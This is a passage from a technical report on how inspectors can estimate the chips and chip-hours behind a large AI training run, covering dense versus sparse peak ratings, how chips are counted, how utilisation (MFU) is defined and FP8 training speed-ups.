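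For a 7-billion-parameter model they report a speed-up of 1.39 from 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones. That doesn't fit the step counts, because the dense steps would have limited the speed-up to 1.26 even if the sparse steps had taken no time. If each sparse step ran 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, as Madhyastha and colleagues calculate for their method, the whole run would be only 1.13 times as fast.

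Over 90% of the activations in these models were zero. The method for activations first drops most of the columns in each block of the matrix, then applies the 2:4 pattern to the few that remain. This made the multiplications up to seven times as fast as dense ones. If an inspector credits the chip with all the skipped operations, the chip could instead appear to exceed its sparse peak during those multiplications. The sparse peak is therefore neither a good estimate of a sparse run's speed nor a reliable upper limit on it.

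These experiments used far less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP. An inspector should use the dense peak unless the developer can document that it trained with structured sparsity. In that case, the measured speed-up is a better guide than the factor of two.

### Why a sparse model does not need a sparse peak

Developers also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, because each token skips most of the sub-networks. But the weight matrices in the sub-networks a token does use are dense, and the chip carries out every multiplication in them, so the dense peak is the right one for these models.

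The two kinds of sparsity also affect training compute differently. Tao and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which about 58 billion are active for any token. The rule C = 6 × N × D uses the 58 billion, so the estimate of C already includes the saving. An inspector who then chose the sparse peak because the model is "sparse" would wrongly halve the estimated number of chips, since the chips did not skip any of the multiplications counted in C. With 2:4 sparsity, N normally includes the weights that the software sets to zero, so C includes operations that the chip skips. A developer can combine the two methods, using experts to reduce C and the 2:4 pattern to increase the chip's speed.

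### Dense peaks by chip and format

The table lists dense peaks in TFLOP/s per chip, based on the makers' ratings. NVIDIA rates the GB200 by the rack of 72 GPUs, so the figure for one GPU is the rack total divided by 72, then halved if NVIDIA lists only the sparse peak. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists the same dense figures for each GPU. Where a maker gives a single peak without mentioning sparsity, the table lists it as dense. A dash means that the chip does not support the format or the table has no rating for it.

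| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Maker's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | – | – | Dense, with sparse beside it |
| NVIDIA H100, H800 | 989 | 1,979 | – | Sparse |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 296 | – | Dense |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | Sparse |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Sparse, with dense beside it for FP4 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | Sparse, with dense beside it for FP4 |
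| NVIDIA GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Sparse, with dense beside it for FP4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | – | – | 35,000 | Separate inference peak of 50,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | Dense and sparse |
| AMD MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | Dense and sparse |
| AMD MI455X | 5,030 | 20,130 | 40,260 | Dense |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | – | – | Dense |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | Dense |
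| AWS Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | Dense |
| AWS Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | Dense |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (FP16) | – | – | Dense |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | Dense |

NVIDIA made the H800 and H20 for China under US export rules. The H800 has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the H100, but the H20's peaks are only 15% as high. An inspector who recorded an H20 as "an H100-type chip" would overestimate its speed more than sixfold.

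The MI455X's headline peak figure is dense, although AMD doesn't label it as such. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X* reports that the older MI355X has eight compute chiplets, each with 32 active compute units, and that each unit performs 8,192 FP8 operations per cycle. At 2.4 GHz, that gives a dense peak of 5.03 PFLOP/s. AMD lists the MI455X's peak in 8-bit formats as four times the MI355X's, and four times 5.03 is just over 20.1 PFLOP/s.

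But AMD isn't consistent about this. In a brochure for the MI350 series, AMD puts the MI355X's FP8 peak 93% above the MI300X's "with structured sparsity". The dense peaks differ by about the same percentage, so the comparison holds, but a reader who looked up the underlying peaks could end up using a sparse figure.

### Where simple rules fail

On most NVIDIA chips, an inspector can halve the sparse peak to get the dense one, but this fails for the GB300 in FP4. NVIDIA rates a GB300 rack at 1,440 PFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, or 20 and 15 PFLOP/s per GPU. The GB200 has the same sparse peak per GPU, but its dense peak is only 10 PFLOP/s. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the FP8 and BF16 rates did not change from the GB200 to the GB300, so the GB300's dense FP4 peak is three times its dense FP8 peak.

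The GB300's dense peak is 15 PFLOP/s, but halving its sparse peak of 20 gives 10. Assuming that the rate doubles each time the number of bits halves gives the same wrong figure. People also make the opposite mistake of doubling the dense peak to get the sparse one. An unofficial comparison of NVIDIA chips by Sun lists the B300 at 15 PFLOP/s dense and 30 sparse, which is what doubling gives, but NVIDIA lists only 20 sparse even for the faster GB300.

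NVIDIA's GB300 table lists both dense and sparse peaks for FP4, but only the sparse peak, 720 PFLOP/s, for FP8. Dividing the dense FP4 peak of 1,080 PFLOP/s by 720 suggests that FP4 is 1.5 times as fast as FP8, when the dense-to-dense ratio is 3. Copying the page as plain text also turns the dense FP4 peak from 1080 into 10802 by joining a footnote number to it, so software that collects specifications automatically could easily record a peak ten times too high.

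Two formats with the same number of bits can run at different speeds. INT8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits, runs as fast as FP8 on the H100 and GB200. On the GB300 rack, the INT8 rate is only 24 POP/s (24 × 10^15 operations per second), compared with 720 POP/s on the GB200 rack, while the FP8 rate is the same on both. Halving the number of bits also does not always double the peak rate. On Trainium3, FP4 is no faster than FP8. On AMD's MI455X, the FP8 peak is four times the BF16 peak, because AMD quadrupled the 8-bit rate of the previous generation but only doubled the 16-bit rate.

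Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell, has two peaks for FP4. Sun lists 35 PFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference (running a finished model). The ratio is about 1.4, so a rule for converting sparse peaks to dense ones does not apply. An inspector checking a training run should use 35, because using 50 would make the chip count 30% too low.

The same silicon can also have several ratings. NVIDIA rates the GPU in a GB200 system about 11% higher than a standalone B200 because the system allows it 1,200 watts instead of 1,000. The B100, a 700-watt version that fits into servers built for the H100, has a dense FP4 peak of 7 PFLOP/s, compared with 9 for the B200 and 10 for the GB200. The GB300 has the same 11% advantage over the B300. If a declaration lists only "Blackwell", the GB ratings are the better guess, since Epoch AI finds that most of these GPUs go into 72-GPU racks.

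### What counts as one chip

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that holds one or more dies. The distinction made no difference for the A100 and H100, which have one GPU die each, but a B200 has two. Chips and Cheese reports that each B200 die has 74 active SMs and that software treats the pair as a single GPU with 148 SMs.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs and 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting Blackwell dies. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so the 6 million were 3 million packages, while each Hopper package contains one, so that figure remains 4 million. Counted by package, NVIDIA had shipped 25% fewer Blackwell GPUs than Hopper GPUs, rather than 50% more.

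Epoch AI's estimate, based on NVIDIA's revenue and chip prices, was 2.54 million Blackwell packages over the same period. That is about 15% below 3 million, a plausible error for this kind of estimate, but less than half of 6 million.

The peaks in the table above are for whole packages, so multiplying 6 million dies by the GB200's dense BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s would give twice the true total. The peak per die is 1,250 TFLOP/s, which is only 26% more than an H100's. Much of Blackwell's advantage in BF16 comes from putting two dies in one package.

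The name "GB200" can also be ambiguous. NVIDIA uses it for a "superchip", a board with one CPU and two Blackwell GPUs, but a declaration of 10,000 GB200s could mean either 10,000 GPUs or 10,000 superchips, which contain 20,000 GPUs and 40,000 dies. The superchip's listed FP4 peak of 40 PFLOP/s is for two GPUs with sparsity, so it is four times the dense peak of one GPU.

Counting dies is even less useful for other products. AMD's MI455X has eight compute chiplets, plus other dies for memory traffic and connections. According to Sun, Rubin has two GPU dies and the planned Rubin Ultra has four.

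Software doesn't give a reliable count either. An operator can divide an H100 into as many as seven separate instances, and an MI455X into as many as eight partitions, each of which can serve a different virtual machine. An inspector who counted instances or partitions would count one chip as several. Counting packages by their physical identifiers, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, avoids the problem as long as the inspector also uses the peak figure for a whole package.

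## What utilisation measures and how its definition shifts the answer

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. An error in utilisation changes the chip count as much as an error in the peak. Developers calculate utilisation in several ways, and one run from 2026 has a utilisation of 21% or 13%, depending mainly on which hours are included.

The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

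MFU = model FLOP per second / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Model FLOP are the operations that the forward and backward passes require, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is based on the operations the chips actually perform, including any they repeat. Both definitions date from Chowdhery and colleagues' 2022 paper on Google's PaLM language model. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) adopted them for tests on NVIDIA's A100.

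MFU is also the ratio of a run's actual speed in tokens per second to its highest possible speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the highest speed by dividing the chip's peak FLOP/s by the FLOP per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B takes 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token at six operations per parameter, so an H100 at its dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s could process about 407 tokens per second. In Meta's run, each chip averaged about 141 tokens per second, or 35% of that speed.

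### The peak in the denominator

Meta's model card puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million H100-hours. Dividing the simple estimate of its training compute by those hours gives:

3.8 × 10^25 / (30.84 × 10^6 × 3600) = 342 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip

That is 35% of the H100's dense BF16 peak, 17% of its dense FP8 peak and 9% of its sparse FP8 peak. All three percentages describe the same run, so readers can't interpret an MFU without knowing which peak it uses.

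Meta trained the model in BF16, so the BF16 peak is the natural choice for calculating utilisation. The choice is less obvious for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained largely in FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an MFU of 43.7% on 2,048 H800s, calculated against the BF16 peak. Against the FP8 peak, it would be about 22%. An inspector who assumed that the 43.7% referred to the FP8 peak would calculate that each chip delivered 865 TFLOP/s instead of 432, and would expect half as many chips as the run needed.

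*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, avoids this ambiguity by using the BF16 peak for every chip, so an efficient FP8 run could have an MFU above 100%.

Naming the format may not be enough, because sources also give different peaks for the same chip in the same format. The AI company Reflection trained its language model Beam in BF16 on GB300s, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates MFU with 2,250 TFLOP/s, the peak of a B300. The GB300 is rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s, so multiplying Beam's MFU by that rating would overstate its training speed by 11%.

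The gap is larger for Huawei's chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Huawei's Ascend systems, infers a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per chip from training logs. The Ascend 910C's 16-bit rating is 800 TFLOP/s. The 910C has two dies, so the 353 figure may be for a single die, but two dies would still total only 706 TFLOP/s.

An inspector can avoid these problems by using the delivered rate, which is the model FLOP per second that each chip achieved in a real run:

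delivered rate = C / (number of chips × seconds) = MFU × peak

Peak FLOP/s cancels out of the chip-hour calculation because it is the denominator of MFU. Chip-hours are then C / (delivered rate × 3600), where C is training compute in FLOP and the delivered rate is in FLOP/s per chip. At Llama's 342 TFLOP/s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 81 million H100-hours, or 37,600 chips for 90 days. Assuming 40% of the BF16 peak gave 32,500 chips, so that assumption was somewhat optimistic.

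The delivered rate applies only to the chip it came from, and a different kind of model may run faster or slower on that chip. The rate must also come from another run whose chip-hours are known, because a rate based on the declaration under inspection would make the check circular. Although the peak cancels out, the operation count in the numerator does not, so the inspector still needs to know which operations the developer included.

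### Recomputed activations

The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Developers can instead discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass. Full recomputation adds another forward pass, or 2N operations per token, to the usual 6N. The chips then perform about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^25 model FLOP.

In one test in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, full recomputation increased the time for a single layer by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. The paper proposes recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this adds just 2.7% to the number of operations.

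The paper's largest test, on a trillion-parameter model using 512 A100s, shows the difference between MFU and HFU. With the new method, which also divides up the activations more efficiently, one training step took 71.5 seconds, with an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. With full recomputation it took 94.4 seconds, which implies an MFU of about 43% but an HFU of about 57%. The chips were equally busy in both cases, but with full recomputation they spent a quarter of their time repeating work.

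The rule C = 6 × N × D does not include repeated work, so an inspector who uses it should pair it with MFU. Using the 57% HFU instead for the slower run would make the estimated chip-hours 25% too low.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models could lead to the same mistake. Developers may leave out recomputed activations, but the hardware formula multiplies chips, time and peak by "GPU utilisation", and the guidelines do not specify whether this means MFU or HFU. A developer who used HFU after full recomputation would report a third too much compute, using up most of the 30% margin of error the guidelines allow. NVIDIA's monitoring software uses "GPU utilisation" for something else, the share of time in which the chip was running any program, which can be close to 100% when MFU is 20%.

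Many large runs now avoid activation recomputation. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on sequences of 8,000 tokens without it, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Reflection did not need it when pretraining Beam. Reflection did use full recomputation later, for reinforcement learning on long sequences, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

### Attention and embeddings

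A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so attention doesn't need to compare a token with later ones, a restriction called causal masking. In a square grid of comparisons, with a row and a column for each token, only the lower triangle is needed, which is about half the grid. Some developers count the whole grid, some count half, and others leave attention out, as 6 × N × D does. Counting the lower triangle gives 6 × S × d × L operations per token, which is what *CWM* counts, and counting the full grid gives twice that.

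*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the same training steps ran at 432 TFLOP/s counting the full attention grid and 385 TFLOP/s counting only the lower triangle, or MFUs of 43.7% and 38.9%. Leaving out the lower triangle as well would give about 338 TFLOP/s, or 34%. An inspector who calculated C with the simple rule and divided it by 432 TFLOP/s would underestimate chip-hours by 22%.

Over the whole Llama 3.1 405B run, counting only the lower triangle of the attention grid raises the simple total by about 7%, to nearly 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the full grid would raise it by about 15%. Erben and colleagues' detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so they probably counted the lower triangle.

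Estimating attention FLOP from sequence length alone can give too high a figure, because developers often pack several short documents into one sequence and prevent tokens in one document from attending to those in another. Reflection did this for Beam. Attention was about 2% of the model FLOP in pretraining, and the company left it out of its MFU calculation.

The European Commission's guidelines accept the simple rule for "large" dense models, defined in a footnote as those with many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. Nearly every model passes that test, since even a 131,000-token input sets the threshold at only about 11,000 parameters. The footnote seems to use the number of parameters where it should use the model's width, because attention's share of the computation depends on the sequence length divided by 12 times the width. Llama's width of 16,384 isn't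 much more than 11,000, and attention is far from negligible with a 131,000-token input.

Embeddings matter much less in large models. The input embedding is a table that gives each token its starting values. The chip looks these values up without any multiplication, so the table's parameters should not count towards N. The output layer, which turns the final values into a score for every possible next token, is often the same size but does involve multiplication. Reflection counts the output layer and excludes the input table.

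In Llama 3.1 405B, the input embedding table and the output layer each have about 2 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model. But in a model with 1 billion parameters, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the input table would have 307 million parameters. Including them in the FLOP count would inflate the model's MFU by 44%.

### Restarts and idle time

Developers often measure MFU while training runs smoothly, but their chip-hours also include time lost to crashes, restarts and repeated work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough detail to separate smooth training from this lost time. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, with an MFU of 21% when the run was at full speed.

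During that time the run recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first training step and another 34 minutes to reach 90% of full speed. These slow periods reduced the average MFU over all steps to 18%. The run's goodput was 77%, meaning that 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest included restarts, work lost when the run went back to an earlier saved version, and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else.

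Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an MFU of about 14% for the whole period. Beam's parameter and token counts give a similar answer. Training its 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection used 3.23 million chip-hours, so the delivered rate was 287 TFLOP/s per chip, or 13% of the peak figure the company used.

An inspector who relied on the 21% figure would estimate 1.96 million chip-hours, or about 3,700 chips over the same period. Reflection used 6,144, so if it had declared only 3,700, the inspector would have missed 40% of the chips.

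Even 6,144 is less than the total of 6,912 GPUs in the 96 racks. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs in the meantime. An honest declaration could give either number, so inspectors should ask whether it includes spares.

Reliability can also change a lot within one run. After Reflection fixed several problems, goodput rose to 92.3% over the last fifth of the training steps. A mature system might therefore need far fewer chip-hours than Beam's average suggests.

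### Why Meta's figures for Llama are higher

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports higher utilisation than the 35% calculated from Meta's total chip-hours:

| Chips | Sequence length (tokens) | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Attention explains part of the difference. The speed fell only from 400 to 380 TFLOP/s when sequences became sixteen times as long, which suggests that Meta counted attention. Attention adds at least 67% to the simple count at that length, so leaving it out would reduce the 380 TFLOP/s figure to at most 228 TFLOP/s. For the whole run, the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP raises the delivered rate from 342 to 366 TFLOP/s, or 37% of peak.

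Interruptions could explain the rest. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If the chips ran at 400 TFLOP/s for 91% of the time, they would average 364 TFLOP/s. The close match is partly luck, because parts of the run went at 430 or 380 TFLOP/s and Meta may have counted attention in full. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware failures reduced Llama's MFU by only about 1%, although planned maintenance and saving the model also take time.

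An inspector who combined Meta's 41% with the simple rule would expect 26 million chip-hours, 16% fewer than Meta used. This error is small compared with the error from choosing the wrong peak, but it would lead the inspector to mistake a slightly incomplete declaration for an honest one.

### How closely the two methods agree

The same mismatch appears when someone estimates training compute from the hardware. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours at 41% of peak give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.18 times the simple estimate. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average (standard deviation 0.68).

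This spread matters more to an inspector than the average. Erben and colleagues treat the 1.4 as the higher estimate divided by the lower one, a ratio that can't be less than 1. If every ratio had been between 1 and 2, the standard deviation could not have been above 0.5. The estimates for at least one model must therefore have differed by more than the factor of two that they elsewhere describe as the maximum. The two sets of estimates correlate strongly, with an R² of 0.897, but that is weak evidence of close agreement if the models vary greatly in size.

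Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators take the geometric mean of the two estimates. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. This is a reasonable way to settle on one number for a legal threshold, but it doesn't make either estimate more accurate. It is also little use for checking declared chips, because the hardware estimate depends on the declaration. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilisation.

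A 1.4-fold gap can amount to thousands of chips. If an inspector estimates that a run needed 32,500 H100s and the developer declares 23,200, the difference is no larger than the average gap between two methods applied honestly.

### Utilisation in recent runs

Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large training runs, but some recent runs fall well below that. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, reports a median MFU of 18.7% for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s, and 20.3% to 20.7% for a smaller model. These figures leave out time spent saving and testing the models, so the averages over all chip-hours would be lower.

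| Run | Chip | MFU | Peak used (TFLOP/s) | Delivered rate (TFLOP/s) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 35% | 989 | 342 | All chip-hours, no attention |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 43.7% | 989 | 432 | Training steps, full attention |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 38.9% | 989 | 385 | Training steps, half of attention |
| Turkish legal model, 4B | H100 | 18.7% | 989 | 185 | Median, without saving and testing |
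| Beam | GB300 | 21% | 2,250 | 473 | Full speed, no attention |
| Beam | GB300 | 13% | 2,250 | 287 | All chip-hours, no attention |

Despite Beam's low MFU, each of its chips at full speed delivered more FLOP/s than an H800 did for DeepSeek-V3. The trillion-parameter test in 2022 had an MFU of 56.3%, but on A100s that was only 176 TFLOP/s per chip. Peaks have risen faster than the speeds developers achieve, and Blackwell chips often can't hold their rated clock speed because of power limits. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, which requires chips to exchange a lot of data.

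Beam's MFU fell further in the next stage of training, to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this drop may come from how MFU is calculated, since Reflection's measure leaves out attention compute, which usually grows with sequence length.

MFU can be calculated differently for Google's TPUs than for GPUs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* estimates the operations of GPU runs from the model's design, but for TPUs it adds up the operations that Google's software recorded and divides them by the time the chips spent on them. That excludes time spent waiting, so it can give a higher MFU than dividing by the total time. MFU from running a finished model cannot substitute for training MFU, because running the model involves no backward pass. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports an MFU of 76% for a 540-billion-parameter model on 64 TPU v4 chips, but only when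 processing input in large batches.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* counts half of the attention FLOPs and only the active experts for its Ascend runs, so its method is close to the one behind the causal figure for DeepSeek-V3. But sources give Ascend peaks of both 353 and 800 TFLOP/s, so an inspector should ask for the delivered rate.

The European Commission's worked example for an H100 run assumes 50% utilisation, so 370,000 chip-hours give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At Llama's delivered rate, the same hours would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

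The choice matters even more for newer chips. At 40% of the GB300's dense BF16 peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 12,900 chips for 90 days. At the rate Reflection achieved over its whole Beam run, the same computation would need 44,800. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and a more experienced developer might do much better. But an inspector who assumed 40% for a run as slow as Beam's would accept a declaration that left out 70% of the chips.

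## FP8 training and the chip-hours it saves

In NVIDIA's main comparison of FP8 and BF16 training, FP8 used 22% to 35% fewer chip-hours. The H100's FP8 peak is double its BF16 peak, but the chip-hours didn't fall by half because part of every training step still runs in BF16 or FP32.

### What runs in FP8

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. Training each layer takes three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. These give the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and all three can run in FP8.

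At the start of a training step, the software makes an FP8 copy of the layer's weights and converts the incoming activations to FP8. The tensor cores multiply the two, add up the products in a wider format and output the result in BF16. Normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size, and the token comparisons in attention usually stay in BF16 or FP32. In the backward pass, the software converts the gradients of the layer's output to FP8. It multiplies them by the weights to get the gradients for the previous layer, and by the stored activations to get the gradients for the weights. The optimiser then uses the weight gradients to update a master copy of the weights in FP32.

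Training needs the master copy because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding, as small terms are in a long sum kept in a narrow format. If a weight is 1 and each step should raise it by 0.001, it would never change if stored only in E4M3. In FP32 the increases add up, and after 63 steps the FP8 copy moves to the next value, 1.125.

DeepSeek followed this pattern for DeepSeek-V3. It also kept the embeddings, the output layer and the routers, which choose each token's experts, in BF16 or FP32. FP8 can still cover nearly all the arithmetic in a large dense model. In Llama 3.1 405B with sequences of 8,000 tokens, attention comparisons and the output layer make up less than 5% of the operations.

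Adding FP8 products caused DeepSeek more trouble than multiplying FP8 numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that tensor cores in NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, keep only 13 fraction bits when they add FP8 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moved partial sums out of the tensor cores at short intervals and added them in FP32. The peak FP8 rate does not account for the time these transfers take.

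### Per-tensor, block-wise and MXFP8 scaling

FP8 values need scale factors, and developers can choose how many values share one. NVIDIA compares four recipes:

| Recipe | What shares a scale | Speed-up | Stability | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor, delayed | A whole tensor | High | Moderate | Small dense models |
| Per-tensor, current | A whole tensor | High | Good | Medium-sized dense models |
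| Block-wise | A block, such as 128 × 128 values | Medium | High | Mixture-of-experts models |
| MXFP8 | 32 values | Medium | High | All models, on Blackwell chips |

Delayed scaling bases the scaling factor on the largest values from earlier steps, so a sudden outlier can exceed FP8's range. Current scaling uses the largest value in the current tensor. DeepSeek used block-wise scaling, with one factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. These smaller groups let DeepSeek use E4M3 for gradients, where earlier recipes used E5M2, which has a wider range.

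Finer scaling slows training, especially on Hopper chips, whose tensor cores can't apply the block scales themselves. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply the MXFP8 scales, but MXFP8 is still slower. The June 2026 edition of *Performance*, NVIDIA's page of benchmarks for its training software, shows Llama 3.1 405B running 7% slower in MXFP8 than in the other FP8 recipe on the GB200, and 9% slower on the GB300. The 2025 edition shows DeepSeek-V3 running 4% slower on H100s with DeepSeek's block-wise scaling than with per-tensor scaling.

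### Loss compared with BF16

An FP8 run saves chip-hours only if the model learns as much from each token as it would in BF16. DeepSeek tested this on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the main run. Accuracy with its FP8 recipe was within 0.25% of accuracy with BF16, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports the longest comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Perplexity in MXFP8 stayed within 0.5% of BF16 throughout, and scores on standard tests matched. Like Micikevicius and colleagues, the researchers only simulated the 8-bit arithmetic, so the experiment provides no evidence about speed.

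*MOSS* (2025) also reports closely matching loss curves, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a finer scaling method. That comparison is much shorter, at about 5,000 training steps, although the FP8 run continued for another 30,000.

Short comparisons can miss problems that build up slowly. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 8 billion parameters that was switched from BF16 to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using per-tensor current scaling. The loss rose at once by about 0.01, and training then looked stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose much further. The developers went back to BF16. They later got more stable FP8 training by changing where the model normalises its activations, which reduced the outliers.

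*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) doubts the earlier recipes, arguing that DeepSeek would not have needed to write custom software if they had been stable enough to save money. Apertus supports this argument, since it failed with a per-tensor recipe whose stability NVIDIA rates as good. The evidence for block-wise scaling and MXFP8 is much stronger.

A failed switch also uses chip-hours that an estimate from the final model misses. At the FP8 speed in *Apertus*, 300 billion tokens took about 9,500 chip-hours. If the developers discarded all that work, the inspector's C would include none of it. An inspector should therefore ask a developer which formats the run used and when it changed formats.

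### Measured speed-ups

NVIDIA timed dense models in FP8 and BF16 with the same training software. On H100s with per-tensor current scaling, FP8 was 1.30 times as fast as BF16 for Llama 3 8B, 1.43 times for Llama 3 70B and 1.53 times for Llama 3.1 405B. On B200s with MXFP8, the speed-ups ranged from 1.28 to 1.37 times, and a 340-billion-parameter model had the largest. NVIDIA says the speed-up grows with model size because larger models spend a larger share of their time on matrix multiplication and a smaller share on scaling.

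Training s times as fast reduces chip-hours by 1 − 1/s, so a 1.53-times speed-up means 35% fewer chip-hours, not 53% fewer. The table applies this conversion to results from NVIDIA and several developers. Its last column gives the share of the original step time spent on work that would have to run twice as fast to produce the result.

| Model | Chip or source | Speed-up over BF16 | Chip-hours saved | Share that doubles in speed |
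|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | H100 | 1.30 | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | H100 | 1.43 | 30% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 1.53 | 35% | 69% |
| Dense models, lowest | B200, MXFP8 | 1.28 | 22% | 44% |
| Dense models, highest | B200, MXFP8 | 1.37 | 27% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200, MXFP8 | 1.28 | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, MXFP8 | 1.13 | 12% | 23% |
| OLMo-7B | *MOSS* | 1.34 | 25% | 51% |
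| Apertus 8B | *Apertus* | 1.26 | 21% | 42% |
| Ling-1T | *Every Activation Boosted* | 1.15 | 13% | 26% |

The Ling-1T figure comes from *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which reports a 15% improvement in MFU. The table lists this as a 15% speedup, which assumes the improvement is relative rather than 15 percentage points of MFU. The two DeepSeek-V3 figures come from the late 2025 results in NVIDIA's *Performance*.

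Developers sometimes report a saving that covers only part of each training step. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a 22% cut in training time for a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,000-token sequences, but the model's throughput rose by only 19%, which saves 16% of chip-hours. The 22% seems to cover only the forward and backward passes, whereas an inspector needs the throughput of the whole run. In other configurations, throughput rose by as little as 4%.

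The run of 10^26 FLOP that needs 32,500 H100s in BF16 would need between 21,200 and 25,000 with NVIDIA's FP8 speed-ups for the H100. It would need about 16,200 if FP8 doubled the speed.

### Why FP8 does not halve the time

If a fraction f of the step time doubles in speed and the rest does not change, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/2)

If FP8 doubles the speed of the part of a training step that takes a fraction f of the original step time, it saves f/2 of the chip-hours. The fraction can be calculated from the speed-up of the whole step as f = 2 × (1 − 1/speed-up). FP8 would have to double the speed of the entire step to save half the chip-hours.

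*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA report, provides an independent check on f. It reports that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the 69% implied by the speed-up of 1.53. For DeepSeek-V3 the share is under 50%, so doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would make the whole step at most 1.33 times as fast. The speed-up measured on the GB200, 1.28, is within that limit.

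The fraction f is a share of time, not of operations. FP8 covers more than 95% of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 405B but speeds up only about 69% of its step time, because chips also spend time on work with very few FLOP, such as normalising activations, exchanging data and updating weights. FP8 also adds the work of converting values.

Mixture-of-experts models have more of this other work. Their experts are small, so the multiplications are too, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. The Megatron Core report finds that sorting and routing tokens adds about 9% to a layer's running time even after optimisation. Without optimisation, communication between experts can take up to 60% of training time in models such as DeepSeek-V3.

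*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* breaks down DeepSeek's training steps, which took 19.9 seconds each. Chips spent 2.1 of those seconds idle, waiting for work from other chips, and 0.3 seconds updating weights. DeepSeek also reserved up to 20 of the H800's 132 SMs for communication, so as much as 15% of the chip was unavailable for training arithmetic.

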